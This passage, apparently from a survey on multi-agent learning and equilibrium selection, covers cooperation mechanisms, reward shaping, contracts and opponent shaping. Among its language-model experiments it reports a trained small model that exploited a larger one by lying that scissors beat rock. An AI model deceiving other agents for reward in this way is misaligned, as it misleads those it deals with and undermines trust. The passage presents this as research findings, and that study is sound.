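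To see how patience sustains cooperation, suppose both players use grim trigger, which means cooperating until anyone defects and defecting forever after. If neither defects, each has a return of 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects now gets 5, and then 1 in every later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ,

which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. The threat is credible, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is its own best response.

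Patience makes cooperation possible, but constant defection is still an equilibrium at every discount factor. Against a co-player that defects whatever happens, cooperating in any round lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that round and gains nothing later.

Learning doesn't rule out many of these equilibria either. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) studied independent Q-learners that remember a limited number of past rounds. For every payoff combination that the folk theorem allows, they found learned values that produce it to within any chosen margin, provided the players are patient enough. Agents that start close enough to those values and take small enough steps stay there with high probability. The result is local, so it doesn't establish how close agents must start or how often ordinary training would get them there.

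### What decides the outcome in training

The random seed for a training run fixes the initial policies and the actions the agents sample. Near the boundary between two basins, either can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. If one eighth of the starting points lead to stag, no run will reach it in about 26% of experiments with ten seeds, and a researcher could easily conclude that the method always produces hare.

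Stag's share also depends on how each learner represents its policy. The figure of one eighth assumes that each learner adjusts its probability directly. In most neural networks, training instead adjusts an unbounded number θ, which is then converted into a probability, for instance by p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Gradient steps then change the probability very little when it is near 0 or 1, which bends the boundary between the basins. With the same game and uniform starting probabilities, stag's share rises to about a fifth.

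In larger games, agents must also find the good outcome before they can learn to prefer it. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones (2017)*, agents never learned to hunt a stag that ran away, because two agents exploring at random seldom reached it together. In the same paper's harvesting game, the time corn takes to ripen changed the payoffs of random policies but not those of either equilibrium. Such a change can also alter the basins of attraction, so a designer can't work them out by comparing the equilibria alone.

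Exploration can make an equilibrium unreachable. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(value/T), where a higher temperature T means more random choices. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games (2011)* reports that some games have three rest points below a critical temperature and only one above it. In the stag hunt, the critical temperature is about 0.28, and above it both learners come to favour hare wherever they started.

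Lowering the temperature afterwards doesn't return the learners to stag. At very high temperatures both choose almost at random, so stag earns about 2 on average and hare earns 3. They lean towards hare, and each then has more reason to choose it as exploration falls. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning (2020)* gives an example of a potential game where learners stayed at different local optima until a temporary rise in exploration moved them all to the one with the highest potential. In the stag hunt, the potential is 0 when both hunt stag, −1 when only one does and 2 when both hunt hare, so the equilibrium with the highest potential is hare, the worse of the two.

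The learning rate can determine which equilibrium agents reach, even when every value estimate is exact. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) examines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents remember only whether both cooperated in the last round. Each agent has four policies, including constant defection and a forgiving version of grim trigger that can return to cooperation after an accidental defection. Accidents make cooperation harder to sustain. If each agent acts at random 10% of the time, the required discount factor for the payoffs used here rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, according to the paper's formula.

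Where both equilibria exist, agents that jump straight to their best response reach grim trigger from a quarter of the starting points and constant defection from the rest. If agents instead move their values only part of the way at each update, the share that reaches grim trigger can be anywhere from 1/16 to 3/4. Suppose one agent defects constantly while the other plays grim trigger. Each would gain by adopting the other's policy, so whichever switches first determines the equilibrium. With full jumps, each is equally likely to switch first. With gradual updates, the order depends on the agents' initial values and on how much each would gain by switching. In simulations with patient agents and little exploration, nearly all runs from this position ended in cooperation. At other settings, slower updates made defection more likely, so lowering the learning rate does not always favor cooperation.

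### Steering learners into a chosen basin

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, asked how to raise the chance of reaching a preferred equilibrium. They studied Meta-MAPG, an existing algorithm whose update has three parts:

- the ordinary policy gradient, which raises an agent's return against its co-players' current policies;
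- an own-learning correction, for the way the agent's present policy affects its own later updates;
- a peer-learning correction, for the way its present policy affects its co-players' later updates.

The last part, the peer-learning correction, is a form of opponent shaping, derived in a later section. Shcherbinin and colleagues argue that it mostly determines which equilibrium the learners reach. The own-learning correction vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, but the peer-learning correction generally doesn't, so it can change which nearby policies the learners are drawn towards.

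Their guarantee requires that the ordinary gradient already pulls towards the target equilibrium from every nearby direction, with a strength of at least μ times the distance. The correction must also be aligned with the target, meaning that it adds its own inward pull of strength μ_M near the equilibrium. Earlier work had proved that policy gradient converges to such an equilibrium from inside some ball around it. Adding the correction with weight λ increases the radius of the ball covered by the proof from μ/2L to (μ + λμ_M)/2L, where L limits how quickly the updates' slopes can change. More runs then start inside the ball, provided that the initial policies are likely enough to fall in the added region.

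This result doesn't establish which equilibrium the learners reach. The ball contains only the starting points that the proof covers, and the true basin may be much larger. A larger ball therefore doesn't show that the basin has grown, and only the experiments can test whether it has.

Keeping the correction permanently also moves the resting point away from the original equilibrium, by an amount roughly proportional to λ. The remedy, "shape then cool", is to use the correction early and then reduce it to zero. If the agents are inside the original ball when the cooling starts, and stay there, ordinary policy gradient takes them to the equilibrium.

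The main experiments used small games, with 100 seeds shared across the methods. The figures are the percentages of runs that ended in cooperation.

| Update | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient alone | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction | 42% | 32% |
| With both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The prisoner's dilemma result is clearer because the 95% intervals for the methods with and without the peer-learning correction don't overlap. They do overlap in the stag hunt, but a separate test on a grid of 441 starting points supports the same conclusion. The full method usually succeeded from 72 points where policy gradient usually failed, and there were no points where the reverse was true. Most of the 72 lay along the boundary between the basins. Policy gradient's cooperative share stayed at 27% when its steps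 were enlarged to match the full method's, so step size doesn't explain the gain. A much stronger correction raised the cooperative share to 63%.

The evidence from neural networks is weak. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked where neither cook can make soup alone, the median score was zero for every method. The peer-learning method had the highest mean, 4.77, but nearly all of that came from one run that scored 117. None of the 25 runs that switched the correction off partway learned the task. In a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in mutual defection.

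### Rules that select efficient equilibria

In a different approach, agents mostly respond well to one another but occasionally make mistakes. Because these mistakes let them escape from every equilibrium, the long-run result doesn't depend on where they start. As mistakes become rarer, the agents spend nearly all their time in the equilibria that are hardest to leave, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

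In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and chooses each option with probability proportional to ε^(−payoff), where a smaller ε means fewer mistakes. With ε = 0.1 in the stag hunt, an agent reconsidering at the stag equilibrium switches to hare about once in 11 times, because switching lowers its payoff by only 1. At the hare equilibrium, switching lowers its payoff by 3, so the agent switches to stag only about once in 1,000 times. In the long run, both hunt hare about 99% of the time. In any potential game, as ε approaches zero, agents following this rule spend nearly all their time at the joint actions with the highest potential.

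Jason Marden and colleagues designed a rule that, under suitable conditions, leads agents to spend nearly all their time on the combinations of actions with the highest total payoff as the mistake rate approaches zero. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its action, while a discontent one picks at random. After a change, an agent is more likely to become content if its payoff is high. The combinations with the highest total payoff need not be equilibria. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the highest total comes from mutual cooperation, but either player could gain by defecting. Another rule leads agents to the pure Nash equilibria with the highest total payoff, if the game has any pure equilibria.

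*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extended these rules from single payoff tables to stochastic games with a fixed number of steps. In this framework, a critic estimates each agent's return for every combination of actions, in every state and at every step. An actor treats those estimates as a payoff table and applies one of the selection rules to it. At the last step the table contains only the immediate rewards, so the original result applies. The value of the last step then settles, which fixes the table for the step before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step in turn.

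The framework depends on these assumptions:

- With any fixed, positive rate of mistakes, the agents' long-run behaviour must not depend on where they start.
- The probability of each possible change must shrink like a definite power of ε.
- Log-linear learning needs a potential game at every state and step.
- The rules that maximise total payoff need interdependence, which means that no group of agents can be immune to what the others do. This too must hold at every state and step.

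Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on a two-stage stag hunt. Players received 3.75 each if both hunted stag at both stages, and 1 each if both chose hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates each, log-linear learning concentrated on hare, while Marden's rule concentrated on stag. The game and the critic were the same, so the difference came from the actor's rule.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for basin entry, but its assumptions are much further from ordinary training. It applies in the limit, as training time grows without bound and the rate of mistakes falls to zero, and it gives no rate of convergence. The critic must observe every agent's actions and store a value for every combination of them, and ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 combinations in a single state. Every agent must also follow the prescribed rule, which separate owners may have no reason to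 accept.

### Would rational agents choose the best equilibrium?

Rational agents, like crude learners, can fail to reach the best equilibrium, because rationality alone doesn't give a hunter the confidence in its partner that stag requires. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in 1988, but Harsanyi favoured risk dominance instead in 1995.

A player's promise to hunt stag may not reassure the other player either. In the riskier games that Tang and colleagues used, a player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if the other hunts hare. Each player therefore wants the other to hunt stag whatever it plans to do itself, and would promise to hunt stag either way.

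The objection is more convincing when one designer trains and deploys all the agents. Tang and colleagues propose training on many randomly altered payoff tables, testing the policies in the original game and then fine-tuning the best. For the stag hunt, they prove that N such attempts find the stag equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, or about 99.4% for ten attempts. But the designer needs a measure for choosing the best policies. In the games they studied, each equilibrium they found gave the players equal payoffs, so the choice was easy.

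Often no best equilibrium exists. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, and both have a total payoff of 3, so maximising the total doesn't decide between them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player prefers the equilibrium where both get 3, and the other prefers the one where it gets 4 and the first player gets 1.5. Which efficient equilibrium is fair is a separate question, discussed later.

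Even when a best equilibrium exists, agents that aim only for it can lose much of their return if a partner behaves unexpectedly. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation (2026)* reports an experiment on a stag hunt played over time. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. When the partner's behaviour was disturbed, the stag hunters lost a large share of their returns and the hare hunters kept most of theirs. But the stag hunters started with about three times the return, so even after losing two thirds of it they would still earn about as much as hare hunters who lost nothing.

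Repetition can make trying to cooperate much less risky. Suppose the co-player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9 uses either grim trigger or constant defection. Against grim trigger, grim trigger has a return of 30 and constant defection has 14. Against constant defection, the returns are 9 and 10, because grim trigger loses only the first round. Grim trigger is therefore better if the probability that the co-player uses it is above 1/17, or about 6%. The corresponding threshold in the one-shot stag hunt was 75%, because a hunter who misjudges its partner has no later round in which to switch to hare.

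## What each agent is rewarded for

Agents in a stag hunt can reach the better equilibrium if they start in its basin of attraction. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so changing the starting point or learning rate will not produce cooperation. A designer who wants cooperation there has to change the rewards.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q, using the payoffs from the first section. The agent's expected payoff is

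3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to p is 3q − 5q − (1 − q), which simplifies to −(1 + q). This gradient is −1 when the co-player is certain to defect, −2 when the co-player is certain to cooperate, and negative everywhere in between. An agent that follows it moves towards defection wherever it starts, and moves faster the more likely its co-player is to cooperate.

Cooperating instead of defecting raises the co-player's expected payoff by 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q, which is always more than the 1 + q the agent gives up. Independent learning ignores this benefit. If the designer rewards both agents with the sum of the two payoffs, the gradient becomes (4 − q) − (1 + q) = 3 − 2q. This is always between 1 and 3, so both agents learn to cooperate.

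Agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs learn to cooperate with anyone. The gradient toward cooperation is strongest, at 3, when the co-player is certain to defect, because cooperating then raises the total from 2 to 5. If such an agent then meets one trained only on its own payoff, the first gets 0 and the second gets 5.

### Giving the co-player's payoff partial weight

A compromise is to have each agent maximise its own payoff plus w times its co-player's. The gradient is then

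−(1 + q) + w(4 − q).

Against a certain defector this equals 4w − 1, which is positive when w is above 1/4. Against a certain cooperator it equals 3w − 2, which is positive only when w is above 2/3. Below 1/4, agents defect whatever the co-player does, and above 2/3 they always cooperate. Between the two, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. With w = 1/2, the table becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
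|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The payoffs now have the order that *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives for Chicken. Exploiting the other player is best, followed by mutual cooperation, then being exploited, then mutual defection. In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one agent cooperates and the other defects. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) points out that choosing between them requires a further criterion.

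The remedy creates a new selection problem. At w = 1/2, the two agents' gradients are 1 − 1.5q and 1 − 1.5p, so any difference between p and q grows as they learn. The agent that starts slightly more cooperative ends up always cooperating. In the original payoffs, it earns 0 and its co-player earns 5. Their total of 5 is higher than the 2 from mutual defection, so a researcher who reported only social welfare would count this outcome as a success.

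In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five agents in Clean Up, a game where agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns nothing. Agents that also received a share of the others' average earnings collected 1,530 apples in total, more than agents trained with any other method. But the two lowest-earning agents did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing.

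*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures how much weight agents must put on the others' rewards. Its measure is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, giving the rest to the others, while cooperation is still dominant. A weight of 2/3 corresponds to keeping 60%, so agents in this prisoner's dilemma must give away more than 40% for cooperation to be dominant. If they keep between 60% and 80%, the game becomes Chicken.

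A later paper by Willis and colleagues, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), estimated this share for learning agents by starting them off selfish and gradually making them share more. In one seven-player game, agents that kept 46% of their rewards earned 208 in total, those that kept 33% earned 295 and those that kept 29% earned 540. Sharing more than that did not raise the total further. Under full sharing, an agent is rewarded mostly for what others do, so its reward is a poor guide to whether its own actions mattered. It may become "lazy" and let the others do the work.

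### Language models trained on their own rewards

Language models pick up cooperative habits in their earlier training, so one might expect them to resist the pull towards defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma**, with the payoffs used here. The prompts called the actions A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise the game.
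- **Split No-Comm**, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. If they demand more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its demand.
- **Trust-and-Split**, in which they divide ten coins after sending one message each. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. After each round, both see the hands and the demands.

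Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, were trained in self-play to maximise their own rewards, and every model became greedy in every game. In Split No-Comm, the agents demanded as much as possible of every item, including items they valued less than the other player did. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still demanded all ten coins. When both agents did this, each got five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 per agent. They would have averaged 50 if the agent with the winning hand had always received all the coins.

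Piche and colleagues also trained some agents on summed rewards and others with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method derived in the next section. Roughly, the method pushes an agent to help its co-player when recent play has gone well for the agent, and to hurt the co-player when it has gone badly. The table shows average rewards per round over eight seeds in Trust-and-Split for agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B.

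| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on summed rewards are nearly perfect together but do very badly against greedy partners. Generosity with losing hands doesn't fully explain this, because an agent that demanded all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one would still average 25 against a greedy partner. These agents averaged 17.5, so they must have given coins away even when they held the winning hand.

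Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the reward available between cooperators in exchange for protection against greedy players. In Split No-Comm, they earned 109.8 each when paired together, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. When they played a scripted greedy player, they earned 82.0 and it earned 86.5, whereas a scripted unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 to the greedy player's 141.7. They also partly exploited the unconditional cooperator, earning 134 to its 102.7. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a player that always defected.

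A smaller model can learn to exploit a larger one. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen-2.5-7B agent on its own reward in Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and hence that it valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result. When the researchers trained new agents against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, the new agents learned to cooperate because cooperation earned them the most reward.

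Untrained models prompted to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate robustly in the other two games, so prompting was not an adequate substitute for training.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Piche and colleagues removed them one at a time. Besides the alignment term, there is a buffer of earlier versions of the agent, which serve as opponents in some games. There is also a group baseline, which compares each game's return with those of other games that had the same random events, so that lucky hands don't look like good play. These are the average rewards in self-play over three seeds:

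| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term was needed in all three games; without it, agents became greedy in every run. The buffer was needed in Split No-Comm, and the group baseline was needed in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make returns noisy.

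Even the full method failed in 2 of 8 seeds, which converged to greedy play. The averages above therefore mix two outcomes. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split earned the greedy 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46. Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, after which the agents' language drifted and they stopped following the required format. With the same prompt and settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B, also diverged, and their output became malformed after about 400 steps. Piche and colleagues had not tuned the settings for Olmo3, so the method might still work there, but it would need new settings. Even for Qwen, the strength of the alignment term differed from game to game.

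### Inequity aversion

Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's rewards during training, but not afterwards. The usual form of inequity aversion also needs other agents' rewards during training, because it penalises an agent for earning more or less than they do. The agent subtracts from its own reward α times the average amount by which others are ahead of it, and β times the average amount by which it is ahead of them. In games played over many steps, the comparison uses a running total of recent rewards.

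Under inequity aversion, a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5 − 5β and the cooperator it exploits gets −5α. Cooperating with a cooperator is better if 3 exceeds 5 − 5β, so β must be above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is never worthwhile, whatever the weights, because it earns −5α and defecting earns 1. With β above 0.4, the dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt, rather than the game of Chicken that partial weighting produced, and learners may still settle on mutual defection.

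The threshold for β depends on the payoffs. Multiplying them all by ten leaves it at 0.4, but raising only the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 5.5 raises it to about 0.45, so an agent with β = 0.42 would go back to defecting. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma, even before they changed any rewards. However, they set β to 0.05 when their payoffs required more than 1/3, so the failure is better explained by that setting than by a flaw in inequity aversion.

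In the best recent result, agents don't need to see each other's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then apply that model to the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The comparison between agents' rewards also includes an estimate of future reward, because otherwise an agent cleaning the river looks poor even when apples are about to grow for it. In Clean Up, the five agents split both the apples and the cleaning about equally. They collected about 12% fewer apples in total than the 1,530 collected with the most productive method, but every agent averaged around 270.

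This requires access to the other agents' observations and actions during training, which competing firms may not want to provide. It also proved fragile in several ways:

- When agents could see only part of the map, cooperation collapsed. The estimates of current rewards were still accurate, but the estimate of future reward was misleading.
- When two of the five agents valued apples at 2 instead of 1, those two ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the return. The method still shared returns more evenly than its counterpart with access to true rewards.
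- In a harvesting game where agents could fire a penalty beam, inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards nearly stopped harvesting or shot at one another, and their total fell to −1,935.

The last result suggests a risk when inequity-averse agents meet outsiders, because they have a reason to attack anyone who gets ahead, whether or not the attack changes the other's behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, their response to an outsider that always defects is milder because they only defect in return, but this still ends cooperation with that partner.

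### Payments between agents

A designer can let agents pay one another instead of building concern for others into them. Adding a "gift" action isn't enough. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) notes that gifts can't change a game's Nash equilibria. Once the other player has acted, the giver does better by keeping the money.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced an algorithm, usually called LIO, in which each agent learns which of the other agents' actions to reward, and by how much, by accounting for how the reward will change what the recipient learns. In a small version of Clean Up, agents that harvested apples learned to reward the one that cleaned. At several points in training, the rewarding agent could distinguish successful cleaning from firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it began to reward misses too, probably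 because its partner had stopped missing and it no longer saw examples. A new partner could then collect rewards without cleaning anything.

According to *D3C* (2020), LIO also requires each agent to have access to every other agent's policy for acting, policy for rewarding others, and return. That is hard to arrange when the agents have separate owners.

In simpler schemes, agents acknowledge one another's cooperation by sending tokens of a fixed value. For the payoffs here, Altmann and colleagues' formula requires a token worth at least 1. If all rewards grow tenfold, the token must be worth at least 10, although the game is strategically the same. Their method, DRIVE, avoids fixed values by having agents exchange the differences between their rewards. When one player defects alone, DRIVE swaps the two payoffs, so the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 5. Cooperation is then dominant,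 and remains so when everyone's rewards are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by the same amount.

Altmann and colleagues tested this with 20 runs per method in games of 2 to 12 agents where rewards grew, decayed, jumped or oscillated during training. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation, except for brief dips when oscillating rewards came close to zero. LIO's performance held steady in a four-player coin-collecting game but declined elsewhere. In several cases, the fixed tokens did worse than no incentives.

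DRIVE depends on honest reports. A false report can penalise an innocent agent, and if nobody follows the protocol, the agents revert to independent learning. The penalty for defecting exists only in the reward that the defector trains on, so an outsider whose owner ignores the protocol still collects its 5. The swap would deter such an agent only if something outside the agents enforced the transfer.

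### Contracts

Contracts supply that enforcement. Christoffersen and colleagues add a stage before the game in which one agent proposes payments that depend on what everyone does, and the contract takes effect only if all agents accept. Suppose a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2.5. Both players then end up with 2.5, compared with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, so cooperation is now the dominant strategy. Selfish players would sign, because signing leads to 3 each and refusing leads to 1 each.

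If the range of possible contracts is rich enough and every agent can observe the full state of the game, every subgame-perfect equilibrium provably has the highest possible total payoff. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent would want to change its policy at any later point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The result requires that agents can detect deviations and that payments are binding. In the model, no agent can break a contract because it directly changes the rewards.

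The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair result, because the proposer can add a fee for signing and take nearly all the gains. With a fee of just under 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer ends up with nearly 5 and the other agent with barely more than the 1 it would have had without signing.

For language models, the strongest evidence comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They told six models from 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, pairing the models in every combination. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average was 0.07. They then added different mechanisms:

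| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with full histories | 0.23 |
| Changing partners, with simple histories | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Each model proposed a contract, voted on the proposals, and then decided whether to accept the winner. Under contracts, the models' average payoffs ranged from 0.45 for GPT-4o to 1.14 for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, so some earned more than they would have under full cooperation and others much less. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population shifting towards the better-earning models, the average payoff under contracts rose to almost 1.

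Contracts don't remove every bad outcome. In this procedure, everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. A single outsider can also block an agreement that needs unanimous consent. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, studied voluntary participation in a related method, in which agents pool their policy parameters to balance their own interests against the group's. Agents that opted out earned less, which gives owners a reason to join if they are willing to share what their agents have learned.

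Changing the rewards can stop a contract from preventing defection, even if everyone has signed it. If all the payoffs double while the defector's payment to the cooperator stays at 2.5, a lone defector keeps 7.5, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. The cooperator gets 2.5, more than the 2 from mutual defection. With the contract, the dilemma is now a game of Chicken, and the agents again have to settle who gives way.

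### Learned punishment

Agents can punish each other without agreeing to it in advance, but some agent has to give up reward to do the punishing. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent trains a separate network to find the actions by others that would harm it most. It treats those actions as defections and penalizes them in proportion to the harm. If the penalties don't reduce a co-player's defections, the agent punishes that co-player less often.

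The simplest test of the method is a public goods game. Five agents can each put 1 into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 from its own contribution and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines a defector by δ, contributing is better when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In simulations, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation even when each one cost the punisher as much as 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only if punishing cost 0.4 or less. The method also achieved the highest collective reward in four more complex games, with five runs of each.

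Agents must be able to see what others do and penalize them. The fine must also suit the game. Tang, Kong and colleagues set a different fine for each game, from 0.4 to 2.1, to offset the gain from defecting. If contributions to the pot were ten times larger, the minimum fine needed to deter defection would rise from 0.1 to 1, and agents with the old fine would learn to defect.

Against an outsider that always defects, the agents gradually stop punishing. This limits their losses, but the outsider keeps defecting. An outsider that cooperates but never punishes is a less obvious risk. The rule for punishing is built into these agents, and an owner who removed it from one agent would spare that agent the reward it loses by punishing, while still benefiting from the other agents' fines. Each removal raises the fine that the remaining punishers need to impose. If only one of the five agents still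 punishes, its fine must exceed 0.4 to deter the others, and no other agent is left to deter it from defecting.

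## Learning rules that anticipate how others learn

Opponent shaping changes an agent's learning rule but not its reward. When the agent updates its policy, it also considers how the update will affect what its co-player learns next. If co-players learn to cooperate with agents that reciprocate, even a selfish agent has a reason to reciprocate. Its designer then doesn't have to build in concern for others or a rule for punishing others.

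### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, known as LOLA. Write θ¹ and θ² for the two agents' parameters, V¹ and V² for their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients with respect to θ¹ and θ². An independent learner increases V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent increases V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the co-player's next learning step, where Δθ² = η∇₂V² and η is the co-player's step size. If the step is small,

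V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).

The agent then differentiates this with respect to θ¹. The first part gives the ordinary gradient. The second part is a product, and Foerster and colleagues keep only the effect of θ¹ on the co-player's step Δθ². The agent therefore follows

∇₁V¹ + η(∇₁∇₂V²)∇₂V¹.

When each agent has one parameter, the added term is η times two factors: how much the agent gains when the co-player's parameter rises, and how much the agent's parameter affects the co-player's incentive to raise its own.

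In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this term makes a LOLA agent move towards defection faster than an independent learner. If the agent cooperates with probability p, it gains 4 − p from the co-player's cooperation, but the co-player's gradient is −(1 + p), so the co-player's incentive to defect grows as p rises. The added term is therefore −η(4 − p), which is always negative.

Memory changes this. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability s after the co-player has cooperated and with probability d after it has defected, while the co-player cooperates with probability q in every round. If we ignore discounting and start all three at 1/2, the gradients are:

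| | Ordinary gradient | LOLA's added term |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after cooperation (s) | −0.75 | +10.5η |
| Cooperating after defection (d) | −0.75 | −14η |

An independent learner lowers both probabilities. A LOLA agent also lowers d, but if η is above about 0.07 it raises s, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. The co-player's gradient is (4 − q)(s − d) − (1 + p), where p is how often the agent cooperates overall. With p and q still at 1/2, this gradient becomes positive once s exceeds d by more than 3/7, and the co-player starts learning to cooperate.

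Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs of the repeated game, in which each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98. LOLA agents that had to estimate the gradients from play averaged −1.17.

LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, whereas independent learners picked up coins of either colour indiscriminately.

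### What LOLA costs, and what happens when both sides use it

LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. It also needs second derivatives, which are noisy when agents estimate them from play, and it accounts for only one of the co-player's learning steps. When Foerster and colleagues replaced the co-player's true parameters with a model fitted to its behaviour, the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's colour fell to about 60%. Many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't recover the real parameters from it.

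A LOLA agent also treats its co-player as an independent learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other's learning without having to adapt when the other does the same.

A shared fishery shows how this can hurt both sides. Two boats catch x and y, and each earns its own catch times 1 − x − y, so every extra fish lowers the return on all the others. LOLA's added term for the first boat is ηx, which is positive: by catching more, the boat teaches the other to catch less. With η = 0.5, learning settles at these points:

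| | Catches | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.111, 0.111 |
| LOLA and an independent learner | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.0625 |
| Two LOLA agents | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.08, 0.08 |

If only one boat uses LOLA, it gains and the other boat loses as a result. If both use it, each expands and waits for the other to back down, and both end up worse off than independent learners. They also leave an equilibrium where independent learners would have stayed.

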